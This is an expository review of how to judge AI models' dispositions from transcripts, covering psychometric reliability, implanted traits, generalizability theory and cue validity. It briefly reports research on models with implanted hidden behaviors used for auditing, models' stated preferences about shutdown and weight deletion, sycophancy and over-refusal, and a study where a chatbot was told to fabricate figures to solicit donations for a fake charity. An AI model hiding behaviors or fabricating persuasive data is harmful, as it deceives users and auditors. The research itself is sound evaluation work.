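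A second experiment bears on that alternative. Teams of agents worked on more complex tasks, with 100 runs of each scenario, and the researchers varied which model wrote the trait profiles. In Werewolf, a game of hidden adversaries, agents running on GPT-4o-mini scored 25.3 without profiles, 29.5 with profiles that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and 36.5 with profiles from Qwen3-8B. In most scenarios, GPT-4o-mini rated nearly every agent positively, with little variation. These ratings were a version of "polite and careful" and often brought little benefit. One exception was a research task, where Qwen3-8B agents did better with GPT-4o-mini's profiles (76.0) than with their own (70.0). Still, profiles generally seem more useful when they tell partners apart, which an overall accuracy score may not reflect.

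Usefulness also depends on the consequences of mistakes. An agent that assumes every new partner is dishonest and checks all their work will rarely come to harm if checking takes little effort. Its judgments are useful even if nearly all its partners are honest, which would make most of those judgments false.

### Noise, similar targets and small samples

Correlations between judgments and a criterion also depend on how well the researcher measured each of them. Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that is not random error. Random error in either measure pulls the observed correlation toward zero, and psychologists since Charles Spearman have corrected for it:

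corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of ratings × reliability of criterion)

With an observed correlation of 0.30 and reliabilities of 0.50 for the judge's ratings and 0.80 for the criterion, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √0.40, or about 0.47. This estimates how strongly the two would correlate if both were free of random error. It overstates the judge's current accuracy, because any single rating still contains random error. Correcting only for the criterion's unreliability gives a better estimate of that accuracy, 0.30 / √0.80, or about 0.34. The correction also doesn't account for consistent errors, since evaluators who always mistake evasion for caution will still give highly reliable ratings.

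A second problem is restricted range, which lowers the correlation between a judge's ratings and the truth even when the judge's errors stay the same size. Suppose the ratings equal the true level of a trait plus random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the true levels also have a standard deviation of one point, the ratings correlate 0.71 with the truth. If the true levels have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.29. Leading assistants may well differ this little in politeness or caution, because their developers train them toward similar goals.

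*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how strongly differences in answer quality can affect KR-20, a common reliability statistic that reflects how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.52 for both its verdicts and the error-free answer key. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A researcher who reports a low coefficient should therefore also report how much the targets varied.

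Small samples also make correlations imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.41 to 0.78 with 10 models, −0.11 to 0.62 with 25, and 0.17 to 0.42 with 200. These intervals assume that the models are independent, but five versions from one developer are not. One extreme model can also produce a high correlation if the judge recognizes it and guesses about the rest. Correcting for unreliability doesn't remove this imprecision. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), a correlation of 0.40 rose to 0.71 after correction, but the interval around the 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

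### Dispositions that researchers implant

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating the differences themselves. In *Individual differences correlates of accuracy in evaluating others' performance effectiveness*, psychologists prepared 16 scripts about recruiting interviewers and managers whose effectiveness approached a preset level, filmed actors performing them, and had 146 students rate the performers. The true scores came from experts' ratings of the performances, not from the levels set in the scripts.

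A researcher can implant a disposition in an AI system by prompting it, training it or changing its network's internal activity, and can make the disposition as strong as the test requires. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, changed the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model. They wrote 500 pairs of contrasting reactions for each Big Five trait. In one pair, a boss needs a project by the end of the day, and one person organizes the work while the other procrastinates. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features, to look for features that were active mostly on one side of the pairs. They then raised or lowered each candidate feature while the model answered open questions, and kept those that visibly shifted the answers toward one end of the trait.

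Next they tested one feature per trait on a benchmark in which users describe realistic situations and ask for advice. A trait's score is the share of valid answers in which the model picked an option typical of people who score high on that trait.

| Trait | Feature pushed down | No change | Feature pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
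| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

All five scores moved in the expected direction, though openness barely changed, and at least 94% of answers remained valid. The same changes affected performance on social tasks in ways that resemble findings about people. For example, the extraversion feature improved expressive skill but made the model worse at managing details.

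This is good evidence that a known internal change can make a model visibly express a trait. It is much weaker evidence about how well judges detect traits, because the features were chosen by judges reading the model's answers, which excluded any feature whose effects were too subtle to notice. Which features were accepted also depended on the judge. In a comparison on 723 candidate features, a model judge accepted 286 and a panel of psychologists accepted 138, but both accepted only 103.

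Zhang and colleagues also tried persona prompting, but the prompt for high neuroticism raised the neuroticism score only from 0.212 to 0.221, and the prompt for high conscientiousness lowered the conscientiousness score from 0.870 to 0.861. If the instruction were treated as ground truth, a judge who saw no neuroticism in the prompted model would be marked wrong for an accurate observation. Researchers therefore need to confirm that the model shows the implanted trait in fresh conversations before they test any judge on it.

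Implanting a behavior in a model may have side effects even when it succeeds. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviewed eleven earlier projects, including AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviors. All eleven had measured how often the model showed the intended behavior, but none had fully measured whether it could still hold an ordinary conversation. In one pair of models, both showed the implanted quirk about 71% of the time, but one chatted normally while the other repeated itself. A judge might correctly notice that something was wrong with the repetitive model without learning anything about its quirk.

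Such damage can also hide a disposition, so implants can make judges look worse than they are, as well as better. Wang and colleagues describe models that follow a secret rule when advising on car purchases. The original developers had trained these models to answer only yes or no, and one model gave no reasons even when asked, which left investigators with less evidence. Retraining 80 of the models on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers brought their conversation and written reasoning closer to those of the unmodified model.

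Whether an implanted trait resembles one that arose in ordinary training is an open question. Ordinary assistants also acquire their manner from example conversations and raters' preferences, so a trait implanted with varied data has a similar origin. But most implants come from narrow data that teach one behavior intensively. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training leaves signs of its topic in the network's internal activity. Mixing in unrelated data reduced these signs but sometimes weakened the intended behavior. A transcript reader doesn't see internal activity, but a model trained this way may also bring up the topic more often than one that acquired the trait in ordinary training.

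A prompted trait is probably less like an ordinary one, because a later message can contradict the prompt. *Open Character Training* (2025) checks for this weakness by trying to make the model drop its character and testing whether a classifier can still recognize the trait in its replies. Few implanted traits resemble ordinary sycophancy, which may be mild, limited to certain topics and mixed with real warmth.

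Implants are still the best criterion available for the narrower question of whether judges can detect a known difference, provided that researchers vary the implants' strength and include unmodified models, so that judges cannot assume there is something to find. The wider question needs a second test on released models. If the judges who do best on implants are also best at predicting what released models do in new conversations, implants are a fair substitute. Otherwise, success with implants reflects a different skill.

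## Whether AI systems have stable dispositions

Researchers who implant a disposition and confirm that it worked know that a judge has something to find. Nobody knows this in advance about a released model, and an old argument from psychology suggests that there may be little to find:

1. A judgment that a target has a trait can be accurate only if something fairly stable in the target corresponds to it.
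2. Behavior varies a great deal with the situation.
3. The more behavior depends on the situation, the less stable character there is to judge.
4. Judgments of character will therefore often be wrong, or right by luck, however skilled the judge.

The first premise follows from what "trait" means. Psychologists spent years arguing about the rest.

### The person–situation debate

The argument gets its force from Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Mischel reviewed earlier research and found that trait measures rarely correlated above 0.30 with behavior in a particular situation. Behavior in one situation predicted behavior in another about as poorly. Other experiments suggested that even trivial circumstances affect moral behavior. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that the smell of cinnamon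 rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. Situationists take such results as evidence against character traits. Their critics question the experiments or define traits in a way that allows behavior to vary with the situation.

People can have stable traits even if their behavior varies between situations, as long as those who talk most at a party also talk most in a library. The low correlations in Mischel's review were more damaging to the idea of traits because they meant that people's ranking also changed between situations.

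Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measurement, much as a single question is a poor exam. Each act reflects the trait along with whatever else was going on at the time, and over many occasions these other influences tend to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the reliability of an average over *k* occasions when one occasion has reliability *r*:

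reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If stable differences between targets make up 15% of the variance in behavior on one occasion, *r* is 0.15. Averaging over 20 occasions leaves the stable variance at 0.15 but reduces the rest from 0.85 to 0.85/20, or 0.0425. The stable variance is then 0.15 out of a total of 0.1925, which is a reliability of about 0.78.

This doesn't make single acts any easier to predict. The 0.78 is the expected correlation between one average of 20 occasions and another. Between such an average and a single new occasion, the expected correlation is √(0.78 × 0.15), or about 0.34, which is close to Mischel's ceiling. Mischel and Epstein could therefore both be right. An evaluator may know quite accurately how much a model flatters in general and still be poor at predicting whether it will flatter the next user. (How many transcripts it takes to catch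 a rare act is a separate calculation.)

The formula also assumes that the other influences vary independently from one occasion to the next. Twenty transcripts from one app share that app's instructions, so averaging them won't remove the instructions' effect.

In 2001, William Fleeson proposed that a trait is a person's whole distribution of behavior, including its variation. Over two weeks, an extravert and an introvert may both show most of the range from quiet to lively. But the extravert is lively more of the time, and this pattern recurs from week to week.

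The idea suits language models because their replies are random draws from a distribution. A model that flatters every user slightly could have the same average flattery as one that is blunt with most users and gushes over a few. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) define a model's traits similarly, by scoring samples of its behavior and looking at the distribution of scores. They call a trait consistent to the extent that the scores stay close to one value. When they repeatedly asked models 100 yes-or-no questions about LGBTQ issues, GPT-4's scores were the least hostile and had the narrowest distribution.

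### What the disposition belongs to

A human trait obviously belongs to the person, but an AI system's trait could belong to at least three things: the weights (the numbers that training sets), the weights together with their instructions and harness, or the persona that forms in one conversation.

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, calls the weights the core and everything around them the shell, and treats any change of system prompt as creating a different agent. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give the example of two medical tools, built on one model, that no test of the model alone could distinguish. When a user asks about a drug interaction, one tool passes the question straight to the model and answers at once, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies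 first.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also gave three models four sets of instructions and collected 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which instructions a model had received rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check it. Instructions that asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets.

Claude may still have a stable disposition here. Helping users check its answers when instructed to is also a disposition, and it may belong to the weights. Jeong likewise treats sensitivity to surroundings as a trait that varies between models. The weights can have conditional tendencies like this one, but a finished product has fixed instructions, so it either helps users check answers or doesn't.

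Some tendencies seem to be specific to a single conversation. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about uncertain questions, such as which player in a game of Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. For each case, they sampled five separate lines of reasoning and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from which line of reasoning preceded them. Answers from one line still helped predict answers from another, so the models' views depended partly on their weights and partly on the conversation.

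Ward and colleagues provide terms for describing a trait over the course of a conversation. They divide the conversation into stretches and score each one.

- A trait is *stationary* if the distribution of scores is the same in every stretch.
- A trait is *reflective* if the expected score in a new stretch equals the score in the earlier one. If 30% of a model's earlier answers were truthful, about 30% of its next answers will be.

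In one study, researchers tested now-outdated OpenAI models by starting each conversation with answers the researchers had chosen. GPT-4's harmfulness stayed roughly constant, while an older model, davinci, mirrored the harmful answers it was shown. Ten untruthful answers at the start barely changed GPT-4's average truthfulness but made it less consistent. GPT-4 was the only model that became untruthful after a longer run of untruthful answers. A judge who saw only the end of such a conversation could easily mistake the effect of the earlier answers for a stable disposition.

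### Style across 80 models

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for traits that persist across both tasks and harnesses. They collected 345,667 agent transcripts from 21 public benchmarks. They then removed unusable records and kept at most 30 transcripts from each combination of model, task and harness, which left 27,803. These came from 80 models in 50 harnesses and covered 12 kinds of task, including software engineering, dialogue and web browsing.

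Zhao and colleagues calculated 318 features from each transcript. Of these, 107 came from a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns, politeness and certainty. The other 211 described the agent's actions, such as how often it planned and how often planning followed an evaluation. They calculated these after a language model had labeled all 947,383 steps by type of behavior. They then subtracted the average effect of each task and harness and ran three tests on every feature.

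- *Stability within a task.* They split each model's transcripts on a task at random into halves, correlated the halves' averages, and applied the Spearman–Brown formula. A feature needed at least 0.70. This excludes features whose averages depend on a few unusual transcripts, and it left 179.
- *Consistency across tasks.* They correlated the models' averages on one task with their averages on another, for every usable pair of tasks. A feature needed a mean correlation of at least 0.30. This excludes features that separate models only on particular tasks, and it left 118.
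- *Differences between models.* At least 10% of a feature's remaining variance had to lie between models rather than between transcripts of the same model. This excludes features on which models barely differ, and it left 79.

Factor analysis, which looks for groups of features that rise and fall together, reduced the 79 features to six factors.

| Factor | What a high score means | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
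| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models |
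| Energetic | Narrates its own checking in an upbeat tone | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, GLM-4.6 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models are near the average |

To check that no single kind of task produced these factors, Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 12 times, leaving out one kind each time. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared almost unchanged every time. The absolutist factor was the least stable and disappeared when they left out dialogue.

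This is good evidence that models differ in lasting ways in how they write and work, but the differences are clear only in averages. The share of an agent's behavior that counts as planning passed all three tests, yet differences between models accounted for only 24% of its variance. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one transcript would measure a model's planning with a reliability of 0.24, and ten would raise this to about 0.76. The 0.30 threshold for consistency across tasks is also easier to meet than it seems. Zhao and colleagues chose it to match Mischel's ceiling for people, but they correlated averages of many transcripts, and those correlations should be higher than correlations between single acts.

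The labels for actions are less reliable. On 56 steps that a person also labeled, the person's agreement with the labeling model was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For planning, it was 0.22. If the labeling model consistently mistook a certain phrase for planning, the resulting factor would still be stable, but it would partly measure use of that phrase. The word counts don't have this problem, although their names can mislead. A model scores low on "responsible" if it writes "I" instead of "we", whether or not people can rely on it.

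Traits also don't necessarily carry over between versions of a product. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about one standard deviation above average on planfulness, and the October version scored about one below. The results also list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, with and without its release date. If both entries are the same model, it was in effect tested twice. The two entries differ by 0.7 standard deviations or less on five of the factors, but by 3.0 on the absolutist factor.

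### Generalizability theory

Zhao and colleagues varied the task and the harness but measured each feature in only one way. Researchers can use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to test whether a result would also hold if the measuring method changed. The theory treats a score as one draw from all the scores that other questions, harnesses or judges could have produced. Each condition that could have been different is called a *facet*. Researchers vary the facets systematically, work out how much variance each contributes, and calculate how much of the difference between targets would remain after a new draw. This extends the Spearman–Brown formula, which handles a single source of error, to several sources.

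Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the theory to models' preferences about their own treatment. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. Hung asked about each outcome in five formats (called instruments), five times per format:

- a choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of what the model would choose
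- an offer of points at a rising cost, with the cost given in numbers
- the same kind of offer, with the cost given in words
- a direct request for the rate at which one outcome trades against another

The models' distinctive preferences, meaning the outcomes each model accepted more or less readily than the others did, mostly changed from one format to the next. Of the variance that distinguished the models, 87.6% depended on the format and only 12.4% held across formats. Differences in the formats' precision cannot explain this, because in 200 simulated studies where the format had no effect, the format-dependent share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

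The generalizability coefficient combines these components:

coefficient = stable part / (stable part + format part / number of formats + random part / number of answers)

In Hung's data, the stable part was 0.028, the format part 0.196 and the random part 0.328. With one format and one answer, the coefficient is about 0.05. With five formats and 25 answers per outcome, it is 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.039 + 0.013), or about 0.35. Unlimited answers to the same five formats would raise it only to about 0.42, because the format part would remain. Hung calculates that a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

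The results agreed within groups of similar formats but not across them. Choosing and predicting the choice gave almost identical results (a correlation of 0.99), and the two kinds of points offer agreed fairly well (0.86). But the choice format correlated only 0.01 with one of the points offers and −0.29 with the other. A researcher who used formats from only one group would see strong agreement and could easily conclude that the preferences were real.

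Some preferences were stable, with a coefficient of 0.89 for human oversight alone. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, Hung found no stable differences between models. These results come from only five models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too many unusable answers. All five formats also relied on what models said they would choose. Hung planned a format that would observe behavior but did not build it.

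Safety scores have a similar problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy. Each model answered the questions both directly and through three harnesses that organized its work differently. Across 60,112 scored answers, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in scores, the model 1.5% and the harness 0.5%.

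The harness has a small effect on average but large effects on particular models. One harness split each question among several calls to the model and then merged the answers. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Opposite changes like these can reverse the models' ranking, and that kind of instability casts doubt on whether models have stable traits. However, the harness also removed the multiple-choice options from most of the calls, so the models were partly answering a different question, and the changes may reveal little about how sycophantic they are.

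Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for an overall safety score, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation used only five models. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. A low coefficient would not be surprising, because the four benchmarks measure different things, and a score that averages unrelated traits can generalize badly even if each trait is perfectly stable. The result casts doubt on the idea that a model has one general level of safety, but leaves open whether a model's sycophancy is stable when measured separately.

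Jeong's results suggest that even narrower labels can combine unrelated tendencies. Among nine small models, following formatting instructions had almost no correlation with giving in when a user disputed an opinion (*r* = 0.002), though both could be called "compliance". With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.66, so a sizable correlation remains possible.

### Why style looks more stable than preferences

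The three large studies differ in more than their subject.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Hung | Gringras |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the study measured | Wording and working habits | Preferences about the model's own treatment | Safe answers on benchmarks |
| Models behind the main result | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| What varied | Task and harness | Question format | Benchmark and harness |
| Measures included | The 79 that passed three tests | All 15 outcomes | All four benchmarks |

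Selection accounts for part of the contrast. Zhao and colleagues discarded three quarters of their features before looking for factors, while Hung's headline figure covers every outcome. If Hung had kept only outcomes with a coefficient of at least 0.70, three of the 15 (20%) would have remained, compared with the 25% of features that Zhao and colleagues kept. The criteria differ, but stable preferences may be about as common as stable habits of style.

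The studies also differed in how they tested their measures. Zhao and colleagues used one labeling model and one word counter throughout. A person disagreed with the labels often enough that a second labeling model might make planfulness look much less stable, while a second word counter would hardly change the pronoun counts.

A model's style has more chances to show than its preferences do. Every sentence a model writes contains evidence of its style, whatever the task. A preference about shutdown shows only when the subject comes up, and in Hung's study it always came up through a question whose wording could influence the answer. In Funder's terms, what a model writes is nearly always relevant to its style but rarely to its preferences.

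Models may also differ more in style than in preferences. The preference profiles of Hung's five models, averaged over formats, correlated between 0.62 and 0.95 with each other, so they did little to distinguish the models. This is the restricted range problem again, in which a low coefficient can mean either that models have no stable preferences or that they share stable ones. Hung's data suggest some of each. The ranking of outcomes that all five models shared accounted for 17.9% of the total variance, but changes in that shared ranking from format to format accounted for 29.7%.

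The traits with the best evidence of stability are therefore not the ones that matter most for safety. A reader who correctly notices that a model plans aloud and writes "we" has learned something lasting about it, but not necessarily whether it is honest or cautious. Even the models' descriptions of themselves correlate only weakly with these factors.

### Context and capability

Shaw and colleagues tested whether irrelevant details sway models as easily as the cinnamon rolls swayed people nearby. They placed short, morally irrelevant stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral choices. Some choices were easy, such as whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim. In the easy cases, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, less likely to choose the moral action, by over 30 percentage points on average. But every kind of story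 had this effect on that model, including neutral ones, so much of the drop probably came from the extra text rather than its mood. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, often showed no statistically significant change.

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave four models and two agent frameworks a Big Five questionnaire, first in neutral conditions and then after telling them, for instance, that they were in a bar or had lost their job. In neutral conditions, repeated runs gave nearly the same scores. The described settings changed the scores, by an amount that depended heavily on the harness. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points on a scale that goes up to 60, but the same model running in a framework called AutoGen lost nearly 20 points in several settings. These are questionnaire answers, and a model that has been told it just lost its job may be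 answering in character. Still, such a large difference with the same weights is another reason to specify which system a judgment describes.

More capable models may be more coherent. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, playing Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They estimated a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the questions about a case, and used it to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

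Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. A rational decision-maker who cares only about the average result should treat three instructions alike: act if the probability is above one third, act as if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or accept a bet that pays two to one. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the instruction described a bet. Smolin and Wilder examined this effect in detail in three models, and it had largely disappeared in the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra.

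These findings concern beliefs about facts, and some of the coherence may come from competence alone. A model that reads a patient's record accurately every time will give coherent answers, but it could still flatter one user and criticize the next. Capability can also make a model more responsive to its context. For example, GPT-4 was the only model in Ward and colleagues' tests to follow a long run of false answers.

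One possible explanation for all these results is that more capable models are less affected by irrelevant text and more affected by text that indicates what someone wants from them. If so, a judge reading a newer model's transcript can worry less about irrelevant remarks but has more need to see the model's instructions and the earlier conversation.

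## Which behavior is evidence of which disposition

A judge who has the whole conversation and the model's instructions still needs to know which features of the text are evidence of the model's dispositions. Friendly wording, hedged claims and refusals are all possible cues. Finding out which are valid requires measuring each cue and the trait it is supposed to indicate separately, across many AI systems, because rereading the transcript can't show whether the two are related.

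### How psychologists test a cue

Samuel Gosling and colleagues studied cues to personality in people's rooms in *A room with a cue* (2002). Observers who had never met the occupants looked around 94 offices and 83 bedrooms and rated each occupant on the Big Five. Coders separately recorded features of each room, such as how tidy it was. To judge the observers' accuracy, the researchers used ratings from the occupants themselves and from people who knew them.

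With these data, the researchers could calculate each feature's cue validity. They could also correlate the feature with the observers' ratings, which shows how far the observers relied on it, or on something that goes with it. Tidiness was a valid cue that observers also relied on, because people with tidy rooms tended to be more conscientious and observers assumed that they were. If observers also took cheerful colors as a sign of kindness, but unkind people had cheerful rooms just as often as kind people did, color would be an invalid cue.

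The observers' ratings correlated with the criterion as follows:

| Trait | Offices | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Emotional stability | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | −0.04 | 0.20 |

People's shelves and walls hold a lot of evidence of their openness. Agreeableness shows mainly in how people treat each other, and the offices seem to have contained little valid evidence of it.

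Stereotypes about sex and race explained part of the observers' agreement and accuracy. Similarly, transcript readers may recognize a model from its formatting and rate it by its developer's reputation. Such a rating can be right even though the reader didn't infer the model's character from its behavior.

### Borrowing cues from people

Testing cues on AI systems takes many models and a separate measure of how each one behaves. It is tempting to skip this work and use cues that already hold for people. The reasoning would go like this:

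1. In people, warm wording goes with a warm disposition, which also shows in how they treat others.
2. Language models learned to write from text that people wrote.
3. So warm wording goes with a warm disposition in language models.

*LEX-EC* (2026), a paper on how language models classify personality from text, describes the known links between people's personality and their wording as modest and dependent on context. For example, conscientious people tend to swear less, and agreeable people tend to use more words for positive emotions. If such a cue had a validity of 0.10, a judge who used it to sort people into high and low on the trait would be right about 55% of the time.

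Several weak cues combined can predict a trait better than any one of them. If 20 cues each correlate 0.10 with a trait and not at all with each other, their best weighted sum correlates √(20 × 0.10²), or about 0.45, with the trait. Real cues overlap, so the gain is smaller. A judge who relies on one striking cue, such as a friendly opening line, doesn't get this gain.

Max Pellert and colleagues defend something like the second premise in *AI Psychometrics*. They assume that models inevitably acquire psychological traits, "metaphorically speaking", from text that contains traces of its authors' personalities and values. But the text has many authors, some kind and some cruel. Although a model may well learn from them that kind words and kind deeds tend to go together in stories, its later training largely determines which author it resembles by default.

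Jeong compared one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after that later training. The attention it gave to its relationship with the user, beyond what the task required, hardly changed (0.12 before, 0.14 after, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the share of cases in which it gave up an opinion under pressure rose from 0% to 50%. In people, warmth and readiness to yield both count as agreeableness. In language models they may have different origins, though Jeong stresses that the comparison covers only one pair of models.

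The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises hold, because a cue's validity depends on how the cue and the trait vary together across a population, and AI models don't come to differ from one another in the way people do. In particular, developers can train a model's wording directly.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 models treat users considerately, for instance by warning them of a serious mistake. Of these, 40 write warmly, and so do 10 of the other 50. A judge who sees warm wording can then be 80% confident that the model is considerate, and the cue's validity is 0.60. Developers then train the models to write warmly because raters prefer it. Afterward, the models treat users the same way as before, but 48 of the considerate models and 45 of the others write warmly. A judge who sees warm wording can now be only 52% confident that the model is considerate, and the cue's validity has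 fallen to 0.12.

A prompt can also make a chatbot's wording a poor guide to its conduct. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o ask people to donate to a wildlife charity that did not exist. They told some versions of the chatbot to argue rationally, with statistics, and others to appeal to emotion. They also told every version to fabricate realistic data or stories that suited its character. The rational chatbots used more numbers, and the 360 participants rated them 0.36 points more competent than the emotional ones. The chatbots' figures came from an instruction to fabricate, whereas precise figures from a human fundraiser might be a sign of careful preparation.

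### Giving models a character on purpose

The best support for the borrowed argument comes from models with prompted personalities. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) paired an agent prompted to be high or low on one Big Five trait with a partner that had no personality prompt. The two made small talk, argued over a refund, decided which artworks to save from a museum fire, or discussed a sad event such as a failed exam.

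The agents' wording followed the human pattern. Han and colleagues counted types of words that an earlier meta-analysis had linked to each trait in people, and the differences ran in the expected direction. In every setting, about 10% of a highly agreeable agent's words expressed positive emotion, compared with about 5% for a disagreeable one. (The neuroticism results are hard to use. Agents labeled high in neuroticism used fewer negative words than those labeled low, which suggests that the labels are reversed.)

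Conduct followed too. By the end of the refund dispute, the highly agreeable agents had given up over 40% of the refund they first asked for, and the disagreeable ones less than 10%. They also reached agreement more often, though the rates depended far more on the situation than on the trait:

| | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the refund dispute | 20% | 0% |
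| Agreement on the artworks | 90% | 70% |

All these rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten conversations per condition, too few to establish a difference of 20 points. The difference between the tasks is much clearer. The agreeable agents settled nine times out of ten in one task and twice in ten in the other. They used positive words at the same rate in both, so a judge could not have inferred this difference from how often they used them.

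A model judge with information about the setting could tell the traits apart more easily in small talk and the artwork task than in the dispute and the sad conversations. Han and colleagues see this as adaptation to the situation, in line with Fleeson's view of traits as distributions of behavior. A simpler explanation is that the setting constrains the text, since anyone who comforts a person after a failed exam will sound fairly kind. In either case, a cue from small talk may be much less informative in a dispute.

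However, the prompt produced the match between words and conduct, because it described an agreeable agent as "kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm", which covers both warm wording and cooperation. The results show that the model can portray how an agreeable character talks and acts. An ordinary assistant has no such prompt, and its wording and conduct may come from different parts of its training.

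Jeong reports results for four models without a personality prompt. The models completed tests of how they treat users and played the Trust Game, in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. Qwen3 gave the most attention to its relationship with users but cooperated least, in 65% of its moves. Mistral gave that relationship about half as much attention and always cooperated, even when its partner exploited it. The correlation between attention to the relationship and cooperation was −0.12. Four models are too few to establish even the sign of a correlation, but testing the borrowed argument requires this kind of comparison.

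Chatbots also don't always produce the cues their prompts specify. Genç and colleagues gave each chatbot one of eight combinations of three characteristics: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The prompts specified the wording, for example that an authoritative chatbot should say "we" rather than "I", ask few questions and avoid words such as "maybe". The researchers generated 800 replies, counted the words, and then had 193 people each chat with one version for three minutes and identify its characteristics.

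| Characteristic | What changed in the text | What did not clearly change | People who identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic or pessimistic | Positive and negative tone | | 89% |
| Rational or emotional | Emotion words, numbers | Articles and prepositions | 74% |
| Authoritative or submissive | "I" | "We", words expressing certainty | 59% |

The middle columns should be read with some caution. Their significance levels are consistent with correlations calculated across the eight chatbots' averages, and with only eight data points it is easy to miss a real difference. For instance, the correlation between authority and "we" was 0.45, with a 95% interval from about −0.37 to 0.88.

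People's errors depended on the chatbot's combination of traits. When a submissive chatbot was optimistic, only 23–24% of participants recognized it as submissive, compared with 58–65% when it was pessimistic. Genç and colleagues suggest that an optimistic tone may convey confidence and obscure the cues of submissiveness. Similarly, people often failed to recognize rational chatbots as rational if they were pessimistic, perhaps because talk of loss and death sounds emotional. A cue's meaning therefore depends on the cues around it, which a fixed list of cues and their validities would not show.

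### One behavior, several causes

A valid cue can still mislead in a particular case because the same behavior can have different causes. Suppose a bank's assistant refuses to explain how card skimmers work to a customer who wants to spot one on a cash machine. The model may be cautious about anything related to crime. It may have misread the question as a request for help with theft. Or the bank may have a standing rule against discussing fraud techniques. The transcript could look identical in all three cases, but the causes predict different behavior if the evaluator changes one thing at a time:

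| Cause | Make the customer's purpose clearer | Remove the bank's rule | Ask about locksmithing instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Probably refuses | Refuses | Probably refuses |
| Misreading | Answers | Refuses | May answer |
| Standing rule | Refuses | Answers | Answers |

The evaluator needs to try each change several times, and the refusal may have more than one cause. But the evaluator will probably learn more from even a few follow-up conversations than from reading the original refusal more closely.

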